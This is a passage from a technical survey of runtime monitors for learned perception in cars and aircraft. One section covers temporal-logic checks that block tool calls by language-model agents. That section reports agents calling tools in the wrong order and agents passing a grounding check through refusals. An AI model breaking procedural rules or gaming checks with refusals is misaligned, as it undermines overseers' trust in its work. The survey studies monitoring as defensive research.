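| 2 | cyclist, 0.72 | 5 | |
| 3 | cyclist, 0.66 | 4 | |
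| 4 | cyclist, 0.64 | 3 | |
| 5 | cyclist, 0.63 | 2 | true for frame 0 |
| 6 | pedestrian, 0.70 | deleted | false for frame 2 |

The monitor always needs five frames to return "true", but it returns "false" at the first bad frame. The single countdown is enough for alarms because a requirement that starts later also ends later. To report the "true" verdict for frame 0 as well, the program would have to keep a list of starting frames. The first step must go through the stored identities, not the current detections, or the monitor would miss any cyclist the detector had lost.

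The countdown is a compact form of formula progression, in which a program rewrites a rule after each observation to state what still has to hold. "A cyclist for the next five frames" becomes "a cyclist for the next four". *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) gives a computer-checked proof that this technique is correct for three-valued verdicts.

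A monitor that computes robustness values can keep an interval of the values that are still possible, an idea introduced by Deshmukh and colleagues. In the KITTI frames from the previous section, object 2 is first labeled a cyclist with confidence 0.75. After that frame, the rule's robustness lies between −0.05 and 0.15. In frame 1 the confidence drops to 0.57, which narrows the interval to between −0.05 and −0.03. Both ends are now negative, so the monitor can report that the rule is false one frame after it began to apply. The label change in frame 2 then fixes the value at −0.05.

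An engineer can also write the rule to look backwards, so that if the detector confidently labelled an object a cyclist in any of the last five frames, it must label it a cyclist now. This version flags the same traces, and the monitor can check it in every frame without waiting for later ones. But looking backwards cannot remove a delay that the rule itself allows. If the rule gives a detector five frames to recover from an error, no monitor can report a violation after three.

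### PerceMon, RTAMT and R2U2

PerceMon, a tool by Balakrishnan and colleagues, runs any rule that needs only a limited number of past and future frames. It keeps the latest frames in a queue whose size depends on how many the rule needs. It connects to CARLA, a driving simulator, through the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which programs publish messages under named topics and other programs subscribe to them. CARLA publishes camera images, the YOLO detector turns them into labelled boxes, the DeepSORT tracker adds identities, and PerceMon subscribes to the result. The monitor therefore does not depend on the detector's programming language, and it could subscribe to similar topics on a real car.

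Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two rules in two simulated scenes, one with a cyclist crossing a badly lit road after sunset and one with a half-hidden pedestrian who suddenly steps out. Under the first rule, any object detected away from the edges of the image with confidence above 0.8 must also have been detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. Under the second, an object's bounding box must overlap its previous position by at least 30%. The table gives the average computing time per frame in milliseconds.

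| Objects in the frame | Steady detection | Smooth movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0070 | 0.0073 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Even the slowest of these takes under 1% of the 100 milliseconds available at ten frames a second. But doubling the number of objects from five to ten multiplied the time by 39 for one rule and 27 for the other. If each further doubling had the same effect, 20 objects would take about 20 milliseconds and 40 would take roughly half a second or more. Three measurements are too few to establish the trend, so a developer would have to time the monitor on crowded scenes. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of objects that a rule compares with one another. With ten objects in view, a rule about pairs has up to 100 combinations to check and a rule about triples has up to 1,000.

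The experiments measured speed, not how many detector errors the rules caught. The first rule would also flag a working detector that confidently detects a pedestrian in the first frame after the person steps out from behind a parked car. Balakrishnan and colleagues define every comparison as either true or false, so the result does not show how narrowly an object failed.

RTAMT, on which PerceMon's design is modelled, also has a C++ core and a link to ROS, but it monitors STL rules and computes their robustness values. It suits a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance from a centreline, rather than a changing list of objects.

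R2U2, the monitor that He and colleagues use for their taxiing aircraft, adds signal processing before the temporal rules. It can, for example, use a Fourier transform to detect that the aircraft is weaving from side to side. One temporal rule ignores a heading estimate outside ±10 degrees unless it lasts for two seconds, and another allows at most three such lapses in 20 seconds. R2U2 can also pass the results to a Bayesian network for diagnosis, but their study did not use the network.

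He and colleagues combine both stages to handle a dirty camera lens. In simulation, they first mapped where a dark spot on the image makes the network steer badly. Spots near the horizon and close to the front wheel were dangerous, but spots in many other places did no harm, so a monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would raise many unnecessary alarms. During operation, a conventional program locates any spot and calculates a risk from the map, and temporal rules then check whether the risk persists. The map is specific to one trained network, so retraining the network would require a new map.

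### Forecasting the rest of the trace

All these monitors report a violation only after it has happened, which is too late for a rule such as "stay within 5 metres of the centreline". A predictive monitor forecasts the next few seconds, computes the rule's robustness value on the forecast, and subtracts a margin for forecasting errors.

Lindemann and colleagues were the first to give this method a guarantee that holds for any forecasting model and any distribution of traces. They take n held-out runs and, for each run i, subtract the rule's true robustness value from its value on the forecast:

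Rᵢ = ρ(forecastᵢ) − ρ(actualᵢ).

A positive Rᵢ means that the forecast was too optimistic. The conformal rule then picks the margin C from the sorted Rᵢ for an acceptable error rate δ. For a new run, the monitor stays silent only if

ρ(forecast) − C > 0.

Suppose the forecast puts the aircraft 3.9, 4.2 and 4.4 metres from the centreline over the next three seconds. The robustness value of "always d < 5" is then 5 − 4.4 = 0.6. With 19 held-out runs and δ = 5%, C is the largest error among those runs. If that error was 0.4 metres, subtracting it from the robustness value leaves 0.2, and the monitor raises no alarm. If it was 0.9 metres, the result is −0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm even though the forecast itself satisfies the rule.

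The proof limits the share of all runs that the monitor clears but that then break the rule. The share among cleared runs can be higher. For example, if the monitor clears one run in ten, a 5% limit allows half of the cleared runs to break the rule. An alarm means only that the monitor could not rule out a violation.

In the first test, a simulated F-16 had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. An LSTM, a neural network for time series, forecast the altitude, and 5,680 held-out runs were used to set a margin for forecast error. In 100 test runs, the monitor never cleared an aircraft that then went too low. The forecast was too optimistic by more than the margin in four of those runs, close to the intended five. In the second test, two neural controllers steered a car through a long bend in CARLA. With one controller, a single run in 100 passed the check and then broke the lane-keeping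 rule, and with the other, none did. The monitor rarely cleared a dangerous run in these tests, but the results do not show how many safe runs it failed to clear.

Lindemann and colleagues also tried putting a margin around every forecast position and evaluating the rule on the worst positions within those margins. This shows which part of a long rule may be violated, but it is more conservative and needs far more data. With 200 forecast steps, each step gets 1/200 of the 5% error rate, so a finite margin requires at least 3,999 held-out runs instead of 19. They had only 200 held-out runs for each controller in CARLA, so they did not use this method there.

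### Forecasts in unfamiliar conditions

The margin is valid only if new runs resemble the held-out ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) removes this condition by adjusting the margin during operation with the rule of Gibbs and Candès. This rule needs the true outcome, which is available five steps later, when the monitor can compare its forecast of the car's movement with what happened.

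A wider margin makes up for bad forecasts by raising more alarms. To improve the forecasts, Lin and colleagues save the cases with large errors, group them into clusters, and train an additional forecasting model for each new cluster. The monitor uses whichever model best fits the recent movement. Keeping the original model matters because a retrained one predicted the difficult parts of the course better and the rest worse.

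They tested this in simulation on a small racing car that had to stay 0.3 metres from the walls of a corridor, and on a race car that had to avoid other vehicles. In the results below, the small car was missing five of its 21 lidar rays, and the race car met up to five other vehicles after training with one. Recall and precision here measure how well the monitor predicted violations.

| Monitor | Missing rays: recall | Missing rays: precision | More vehicles: recall | More vehicles: precision |
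|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Fixed margin | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive margin, added models | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

When rays were missing, the adaptive margin did not improve on the fixed one, and nearly all the gain came from the added models. Average warning time also rose, from 3.1 to 4.75 steps out of a possible five. But the added models had been trained on runs with the same fault, so the row for the adaptive margin is a better guide to performance on a fault absent from the training data.

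The guarantee also limits only the average error rate over a long period. With the settings used here (a 10% target and a step size of 0.005), the formula still allows errors on 20.5% of steps in a run of 200, the longest the small car made. The limit falls to 11% at 2,100 steps. Errors can also cluster at the worst moments, and the share of steps that satisfied the rule did drop suddenly at sharp corners. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, but a car that relies on a learned detector does not have exact positions.

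### Many rules from one representation

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that positions are known. Their monitor receives only images, from which a neural network estimates seven safety quantities, such as the clearance ahead. They also want operators to be able to change the rules without retraining the network. Their rules are about past events, so the uncertainty is about what has just happened rather than what will happen next.

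One design, the rolling monitor, estimates the seven quantities for the current step and stores the estimates. A program then applies any rule to the stored values. The second design directly estimates the robustness values of 70 building blocks. Each block is the condition that one quantity was acceptable always, or at least once, over a window of up to 16 steps. Joining blocks with "and" and "or" never increases the largest error, so if no block's estimate is more than 0.5 too high, no combination's estimate is either. One margin can therefore cover every rule built from these blocks.

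The table gives the margins, at a 10% error rate, for the rule that the front clearance was always sufficient. In the first test, a simulated robot crossed a junction with three pedestrians. The second test used recorded traffic from Waymo, drawn as small overhead images.

| Steps the rule looks back | Junction: rolling | Junction: blocks | Waymo: rolling | Waymo: blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
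| 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 2.94 | 1.91 |

The rolling monitor's margin grows because it must allow for the worst error anywhere in the window. At the junction, the robot always satisfied the rule. With 16 steps, the monitor that used blocks confirmed this in 87% of steps, compared with 60% for the rolling monitor. These margins were recalculated for each rule from stored errors, which requires no new data. A single margin for all rules would be at least as large.

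They also hold only for one randomly chosen moment in each run. For a guarantee that covers every moment of a run, the margin for the 16-step rule at the junction rises from 0.56 to 5.61, and the monitor confirms safety in only 36.5% of steps. On the Waymo data, requiring this guarantee reverses the order of the two designs, and the rolling monitor confirms 65.5% of steps while the blocks confirm 40.7%. For an operator who needs protection for a whole drive, either monitor would be inconclusive much of the time. The overhead images are also easier to interpret than a view from a car's own camera, because no vehicle hides another.

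### Forecasting a safety measure directly

Sharifi and colleagues use a model that forecasts the safety measure y directly, without a temporal-logic rule or a forecast of positions. For the taxiing aircraft, y is the distance from the centreline minus the limit. The model's inputs are the recent values of y, the recent outputs of the learned component, and fixed conditions such as the weather. Because the inputs include the component's outputs, a bad estimate can in principle change the forecast before the aircraft has moved.

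The model forecasts a range of values for y three seconds ahead, about the time a person needs to take over. The monitor uses a high quantile of this range instead of a conformal margin. The model predicts that y will be below the 99.5% quantile 99.5% of the time, so an alarm based on that value is cautious. These results for the aircraft come from a temporal fusion transformer, the best of the four models tested.

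| Requirement | Quantile | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centreline | 50% | 0.993 | 0.985 |
| Distance from the centreline | 99.5% | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| Heading | 50% | 0.804 | 0.618 |
| Heading | 99.5% | 0.308 | 0.932 |

The monitor predicted almost every violation of the distance limit with few false alarms. For the heading limit, more than two thirds of the cautious alarms were false, partly because violations were rarer. On a much smaller set of driving data, recall reached 0.985 at the 99.5% quantile, and about 60% of alarms were correct.

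A forecast quantile has no guarantee of accuracy, whereas a conformal margin has a known error rate under stated conditions. A developer can combine the two, since the formula of Lindemann and colleagues works equally well with a forecast of y. The approaches differ more when the requirements change. A forecast of positions works for any rule about positions, but Sharifi and colleagues tuned and trained a separate model for each requirement. For one fixed requirement with a reliable measurement such as GPS, the direct forecast is simpler.

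### Rules over an agent's action log

A language-model agent carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read a file or send an email. Its log is also a trace, in which each entry contains a tool's name, the arguments and the result. The rule "no deletion before a confirmed backup" becomes

□ ∀f, [ delete(f) → once (backup(f) ∧ result = success) ],

where "once" means "at some earlier moment". The monitor only has to keep a list of the files with a successful backup. If the agent backs up a report successfully but the backup of a photo folder times out, the monitor lets it delete the report and not the photos.

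An agent's monitor can check an action before it happens, which is an advantage over a car's monitor. It adds the proposed call to the log, evaluates the rule, and passes the call on only if the rule still holds. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if the log follows the rule before such a check, it still does afterwards. If the model's proposal fails, the program requests another, and after a fixed number of failed attempts it returns an error.

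This works for things that must not happen too early. A rule that every opened file must eventually be closed cannot be false until the run ends, so the monitor can't block any single call for breaking it. The backup rule also has gaps. It still allows deletion if the agent edits the report after the backup, so a better version would require that the file hasn't changed since. The rule could also miss a shell command that erases a folder, because the log may not record it as a deletion. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which applies temporal-logic rules to recorded agent runs, concludes that enforcing rules that depend on history requires a trustworthy record of where data came from.

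*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) measured how such checks affect agents' behaviour. It used 12 kinds of procedure with loops, branches and fixed orders, which required 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools performed simple arithmetic under names such as "tool_a", so agents could not rely on general knowledge. Seven open-weight models each made 360 runs per setting, in three settings. In the first, the program only scored the finished log. In the second, it blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. In the third, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The score is the weighted share of rules that the log satisfies.

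| Model | Scored only | Block and warn | End after three violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Average | 0.764 | 0.855 | 0.747 |

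Warnings helped five of the seven models and slightly hurt the two that had followed the rules best without them. Ending the run removed the benefit on average, because a stopped agent cannot correct itself. The agents rarely repeated a blocked call, so much of the remaining shortfall under "block and warn" probably comes from required calls they never made, since blocking cannot make an agent issue a missing call.

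Most violations concerned the order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of its unmonitored runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order, so a test of its answers would have missed nearly all of these violations. The wrong order does no damage with arithmetic tools, but deleting a file before backing it up can destroy the only copy.

A log can also satisfy a rule simply because there was nothing to check, as with the detector rules whose conditions never arose. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez required every file or function named in an answer to appear in some tool's output. Telling the agents to answer only from tool output made more answers pass, but for the two larger models most of the additional passes were refusals, which passed because they named no files or functions.

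Elkoussy and Perez used tools with no lasting effects, so blocking a call was always safe. They warn that in real systems, stopping an agent partway through a series of linked steps can leave the data inconsistent. For example, if an agent has withdrawn money from one account and the monitor blocks the deposit into another, the log satisfies the rule but the money is missing.

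## Letting subsystems check one another

A car may run several monitors at once, and when their outputs conflict, it needs a way to choose between them. The fullest account of how to do this is Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), an architecture Gilpin developed at MIT in 2020.

Gilpin took the idea from human committees. In a good committee, members see one another's work, so they can correct a colleague's mistake or expel someone who keeps making them. A supervisor sets the goals, and members can complain to a higher committee if the supervisor is at fault. A committee is less efficient than giving each task to one person, but a single bad member does less damage. In ADE, the brakes, steering and power control form one committee because they share a task and a data format. Their supervisor is a program called the explanation synthesizer. It has no higher committee, so a person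 has to change its priorities if they are wrong.

Gilpin's simplified car has three parts: vision, lidar and "tactics", which covers the committee that moves the car. Vision produces labels, lidar produces a cloud of distance measurements, and tactics produces a log of mechanical signals. ADE makes them comparable in three steps:

1. A program translates each part's output into symbolic statements, such as (object 4, moving, true).
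2. A reasonableness monitor tests these statements against commonsense facts and rules, and passes on a verdict with its reasons.
3. The synthesizer compares the verdicts and settles conflicts using a ranked list of goals.

### Reasonableness monitors

The first version of the monitor checked sentences such as "a mailbox crossing the street". A parser picks out the actor, the verb and the object. The monitor looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public database that links words through relations such as "is a", and follows the links to the nearest of a few basic actions. "Cross" leads to "move", which needs an actor that can move by itself, such as a person, an animal or a vehicle. A mailbox is an object that can't move by itself, so the monitor labels the sentence unreasonable. If the sentence says that the mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane, the action becomes "propel" and the monitor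 labels the sentence reasonable.

Gilpin wrote 100 descriptions to test the monitor, half of them reasonable. The monitor flagged 10 of the 50 reasonable ones and accepted 8 of the 50 unreasonable ones, a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 16%. Errors in ConceptNet caused 14 of the 18 mistakes, and the parser caused the other four. In one failure, the monitor accepted a description of a hamburger crossing the street because ConceptNet listed a hamburger as a food and food as an animal.

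A second version also checks a vehicle's plans against rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. A script extracted 221 rules, which Gilpin cut to 90. The monitor was right in all 24 test cases, which combined four states of a traffic light, three movements, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. With so few combinations, this result mostly confirms that the rules were entered correctly. In a separate study, 100 people rated how convincing the monitor's explanations were, giving an average of 3.94 out of 5. But a convincing explanation can still be wrong, like the one for the hamburger, which followed logically from incorrect facts.

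ADE treats a description as unreasonable unless a rule supports it, so a fact missing from the database can cause a false alarm, and an incorrect one can hide an error. The monitor also tests only whether a description is plausible. If a detector labels a cyclist a pedestrian, "a pedestrian is crossing the street" is still reasonable. Gilpin acknowledges the same problem with automatic image captions, which often describe a possible scene other than the one in the picture.

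### The explanation synthesizer

When a monitor judges a subsystem unreasonable, the synthesizer gives its output less weight but does not discard it.

The synthesizer's goals are, in order, passenger safety, the passenger's sense of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. A passenger counts as safe between two successive moments s and t if the car keeps the same speed and direction and no object is a threat at either moment. An object x is a threat at moment s if it is moving, near the car and large:

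threat(x, s) ⇔ moving(x, s) ∧ near(x, s) ∧ large(x, s).

To check a goal, the synthesizer works backwards through the rules to the facts it needs. This produces a goal tree. For "no threatening object", both branches must hold for every object x:

- **At moment s**, at least one of these is true:
  - x is not moving
  - x is not near the car
  - x is not large
- **At moment t**, at least one of these is true:
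  - x is not moving
  - x is not near the car
  - x is not large

A large object moving near the car at moment s fails all three tests in the first branch, so the goal fails. The facts that made it fail then become the explanation.

The definition of a threat is crude because a threat must be large and moving. This excludes a lorry parked in the car's lane and may exclude a small child, but it includes a bus driving normally in the next lane. Pedestrians are protected only indirectly, as large moving objects that might endanger the passenger. The goal also includes keeping the same speed, which the car cannot do if it brakes for a threat. The tree therefore cannot rank the possible responses to a danger it detects.

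Gilpin acknowledges in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* that several actions may each have a convincing explanation. She proposes simulating the consequences of each action and choosing the least harmful, but leaves this to future work.

### The crash replay

Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the Tempe crash in the CARLA driving simulator and ran ADE on the resulting log. They repeated the simulation three times to check that the results were consistent. CARLA could not simulate a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so Gilpin manually added noise to the lidar data to reflect the bicycle's length and set the vision output to alternate between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". The replay therefore tests how ADE reasons about these conflicting inputs, but not whether a real car would produce them.

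| Part | Description | Verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | three labels for one object | unreasonable, because the labels have only their location in common | discount the labels |
| Lidar | a large moving object | reasonable | avoid the object |
| Tactics | fast and straight ahead for the last ten seconds | reasonable | proceed |

Lidar and tactics were both reasonable but led to opposite recommendations. The object in the lidar data met all three conditions for a threat, so proceeding would have violated the passenger safety goal. The synthesizer gave priority to lidar and recommended that the car slow down and veer, because the car was travelling too fast to stop suddenly.

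The lidar description alone is enough to produce this advice. The verdict on vision keeps the system from treating the unstable labels as a reason to ignore the object.

The reason given for veering is doubtful, however. Gilpin's scenario takes place about six seconds before impact, when the real car had more than twice the distance it needed to stop. ADE represented the car's speed only as "fast", and its rule against sudden stops at high speed did not include the distance available. Six seconds is also too early for the verdict on vision, because the real labels did not start to alternate until about two seconds later.

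### The nuScenes test

For a larger test, Gilpin used the small version of nuScenes, which has 18,538 object annotations. She altered half of the objects in each frame, by replacing the label or by changing the object's size by up to two standard deviations. The results are averages over ten random runs. "Correct", "false positives" and "false negatives" add up to 100% of the annotations. Since half of the annotations were altered, doubling the false positives and false negatives gives the false alarm rate and the miss rate.

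| Setting | Correct | False positives | False negatives | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer (every subsystem error reported) | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14% | 15% |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 16% | 6% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 10% | 3% |

Always preferring one subsystem reduced the misses but slightly increased the false alarms. The safety priority reduced both, which is the best evidence that the synthesizer improves on the separate monitors.

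A false alarm rate of 10% is still far too high for a car. One of Gilpin's example frames contains 69 labelled objects, and the monitor would flag six or seven of them even if every label were right.

The accuracy also depends on the errors Gilpin chose. Some size changes were too small to distinguish from normal variation, and she notes that much larger ones would have brought the error rates close to zero. Random labels are often easy to catch. When she relabelled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, the monitor flagged the cone as too tall. But real detectors also confuse similar things, such as cyclists and pedestrians, which a size check is less likely to catch. Gilpin looked for trained detectors whose real errors she could use, but found none for the nuScenes challenges. She also altered only single frames, because errors that last several frames would require tracking. The test therefore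 does not cover the alternating labels that ADE was meant to handle in the crash replay.

Applying ADE to another machine takes considerable work, because someone has to divide the machine into committees, write rules for each one and rank the goals. Gilpin did test a program on a small robot car that turned repeated errors in the log into new rules. The program behaved as intended on 15 test sequences, but these contained errors chosen in advance.

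To check one another, the subsystems also have to describe the same things. If lidar reports an object on the left and vision reports one on the right, the synthesizer has no conflict to reconcile, so it summarises both. On a real car, another program would have to work out which lidar object corresponds to which label, and it could also make mistakes.

Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal (2021) presented ADE to a wider audience in *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles*. In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin (2023) proposes extending the hierarchy to other kinds of robot and combining it with neural networks, but reports no new experiment.

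### Common sense from logic programs

Other researchers have focused on the commonsense step. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021) expresses driving knowledge as a logic program, a set of rules with exceptions from which a computer draws conclusions. For example, if a sign in a city appears to give a speed limit of 85, the program can infer that the real limit is probably lower.

*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic program to infer what the camera missed from the behaviour of other drivers. If several cars cross an intersection from the side, the light facing the monitored car is probably red. If several cars change lanes at the same place, away from any intersection, there is probably an obstacle ahead. When the program's output differs from the detector's, the program's output is used.

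They tested this in CARLA. The table shows how often the system correctly judged whether the car faced a red light in recordings with 200 other vehicles. The last column, calculated from their precision and recall figures, gives the accuracy of a program that always chooses the more common answer.

| Town | Detector alone | With logic program | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 84% | 76% |
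| 2 | 51% | 84% | about 51% |
| 3 | 26% | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 63% | 69% | 68% |

The logic program improved accuracy in every recording, but the detector was so weak that this was easy. In three of the four recordings with only 100 vehicles, the corrected system was less accurate than always giving the same answer. Accuracy understates the benefit in Town 3, where the share of red lights recognised rose from 10% to 84%. Always answering "red" would recognise every red light, but it would also keep the car from ever moving.

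For stopped vehicles that blocked the road, the corrected system was right in 100% of frames. This result is much weaker than it looks because every frame contained an obstruction with a group of cars changing lanes around it. A program that reported an obstacle in every frame would also have scored 100%.

Kimbrell and colleagues also tried checking the rules only when the detector was uncertain, which saves computation. In one test, the obstacles were animals that were not in the detector's training data, and the detector missed all of them. The combined system found 29% of them in one town and 33% in another, without false alarms. It still missed some animals because the detector's uncertainty did not always rise when one appeared. The method also needs traffic, because it relies on observing other drivers.

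### Choosing which detectors to trust

A committee can also consist of several detectors that do the same job. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) trained six detectors on simulated aerial images, each detector on images of different weather, and tested them on 15 mixtures of conditions. Each detector has its own learned rules for flagging labels that are probably wrong. A logic program then accepts or rejects the remaining labels for each detector and class.

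Suppose the fog detector labels an object a pedestrian and the rain detector labels it a vehicle. Accepting both creates a conflict, because one object cannot belong to two classes. If H is the set of accepted pairs of detector and class, the program solves

maximise Pred(H), subject to Inc(H) ≤ δ.

Pred(H) is the number of labels the system assigns, Inc(H) is the rate of conflicts, and δ is the highest rate allowed. Without the Pred(H) term, the program could avoid every conflict by accepting almost nothing. If an object still has several labels at the end, the system keeps the one from the most confident detector.

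This method had a higher F1 score than the best single detector on all 15 test sets, by 13.6% on average. On one of the hardest sets, it scored 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the best single detector and 0.05 for a majority vote, so the detectors were still unreliable in that weather even when combined.

The advantage over voting disappeared in a follow-up, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which used newer detectors and compared the method with a vote among only those detectors that had reported the object. The vote averaged 0.64, and the two versions of the logic method averaged 0.63 and 0.64. The logic method did better when an attacker forced three of the six detectors to give the same wrong label. With 90% of objects under attack, it averaged 0.42 and the vote averaged 0.35.

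The follow-up also replaced handwritten clues, such as "a pedestrian should be on the street", with learned ones. For each detector and class, a program groups the internal features of the training detections into three clusters. It then estimates the chance that a new detection is wrong from its distances to the clusters of all the classes. The final scores differed from those with handwritten clues by less than 0.002, possibly because neither kind of clue had much influence on the final labels. Learning the clues removes much of the manual work that ADE requires, but the learned clues caught only 19% of the detectors' errors on average.

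Leiva and colleagues also used the ground truth to remove phantom objects before combining the detectors. A car on the road has no ground truth, so the published scores leave out these false detections, which a real committee would have to handle.

### Language models as a source of common sense

A language model can supply commonsense knowledge without a database like ConceptNet or a handwritten list of rules. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a monitor that gives a language model a list of the objects observed in a scene and prompts it to reason step by step about which of them could confuse the system. In tests on driving and on a robot that handles objects, the monitor's judgements generally agreed with human reasoning.

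The answers can depend heavily on the model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave the same cases to four models and asked each for its confidence that something was abnormal. For one case, three models gave between 5% and 10%, and the fourth gave 90%. For another, two gave above 80% and two gave 10% or less. All four models are small or old by current standards, so this is weak evidence about today's best models. Even so, a developer who changes the model has to retest the monitor, and cannot find the cause of a changed verdict by reading a rule.

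Models that also take images as input can look for problems that a list of objects would not show, such as the moon appearing where a traffic light might be. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) found that such a model often missed critical anomalies and raised false alarms when it was simply prompted. Guiding it through a structured analysis made it substantially more reliable. Large commercial models were too slow and expensive to run in real time, so the paper's framework uses structured reasoning to label driving images in bulk. Those labels can then help improve a model before it goes into a car.

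## Locating the fault and counting what redundancy buys

When a camera reports an empty road and a lidar reports an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison alone does not show which. Gilpin's system settles such conflicts by comparing explanations, while Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (*Monitoring of Perception Systems*, 2022) use only the pattern of agreements and disagreements. They distinguish fault detection (deciding whether anything is wrong) from fault identification (deciding what is wrong). Identification matters because not every fault is dangerous.

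### The diagnostic graph

Antonante and colleagues describe a perception system as a graph whose nodes are modules, such as a camera-based detector, and outputs, such as that detector's list of obstacles. Each node has one or more failure modes, such as a missed object or a wrong class, and each mode is either active or inactive. Consistency tests link these failure modes. The monitor has to infer which failure modes are active from the set of test results, called the syndrome. It can also use known relations, such as the rule that a module is faulty if its output is.

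Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each report the obstacles in the same area, and three tests each compare a different pair of outputs. A test passes if both outputs are right and fails if exactly one is wrong. If both are wrong, the test can pass or fail, because two detectors can make the same mistake.

| Wrong outputs | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
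| none | pass | pass | pass |
| camera | fail | fail | pass |
| lidar | fail | pass | fail |
| radar | pass | fail | fail |
| lidar and radar | fail | fail | either |
| camera and radar | fail | either | fail |
| camera and lidar | either | fail | fail |

The results identify a wrong output only if at most one output can be wrong. If two can be wrong, the results fail, fail, pass could come from a faulty camera, or from a lidar and a radar that both overlooked the same pedestrian. Three failed tests show that at least two outputs are wrong, but any pair would be consistent with that result.

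A graph is κ-diagnosable if the syndrome identifies every active failure mode whenever at most κ are active. The three-sensor graph is 1-diagnosable. With pairwise tests of this kind and N failure modes, κ can be at most (N − 1)/2, and each failure mode must take part in at least κ tests. The tests must also connect enough different failure modes. A monitor therefore needs at least five outputs to locate two wrong ones. With only two outputs, it can detect a disagreement but cannot locate the fault.

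### Three ways to find the fault

The deterministic version looks for the smallest set of faults that could explain the test results. If the results are fail, fail, pass, it identifies the camera as faulty, since one fault is fewer than two. This diagnosis is wrong whenever the lidar and the radar have both failed.

The probabilistic version uses a factor graph, which combines the prior probability of each fault with the reliability of each test. If f_i is 1 when fault i is active and 0 otherwise, the probability that a test passes is

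P(pass) = ∏ (1 − d_i)^{f_i} (1 − a_i)^{1 − f_i},

where d_i is the chance that the test detects fault i and a_i is the chance of a false alarm about it. The program then chooses the most probable combination of faults.

For example, let d be 0.9 and a be 0.01 throughout, and suppose that the camera is wrong 10% of the time and the other two sensors 2% each. If only the test between camera and lidar fails, there is about a 62% chance that nothing is wrong, a 32% chance that the camera is wrong, and a 6% chance that the lidar is. The program reports no fault, because a false alarm is the most probable single explanation. But the chance that something is wrong is 38%, far too high to ignore in a car. A designer who wants an alarm should therefore base it on the total probability of a fault instead of the most probable explanation.

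The learned version is a graph neural network trained on syndromes with known faults. Each node repeatedly combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours, and the network then labels each failure mode active or inactive.

### Results in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested all three on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in ten simulated scenarios that included an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked one. The system's four modules were camera, lidar, radar and the program that fuses their outputs. Each output could miss or invent an obstacle, misplace one by more than 2.5 metres, or misclassify it. There were three tests for each of the six pairs of outputs, 18 in all.

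They also tried two simple rules. One marks both outputs in any failed test as faulty. The other marks only the output that ranks lower in a fixed order of reliability, from radar (highest) to camera (lowest). The table shows accuracy on 165 test samples.

| Method | Locating output faults | Locating module faults | Detecting any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Smallest explanation | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
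| Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less reliable output | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Blame both outputs | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

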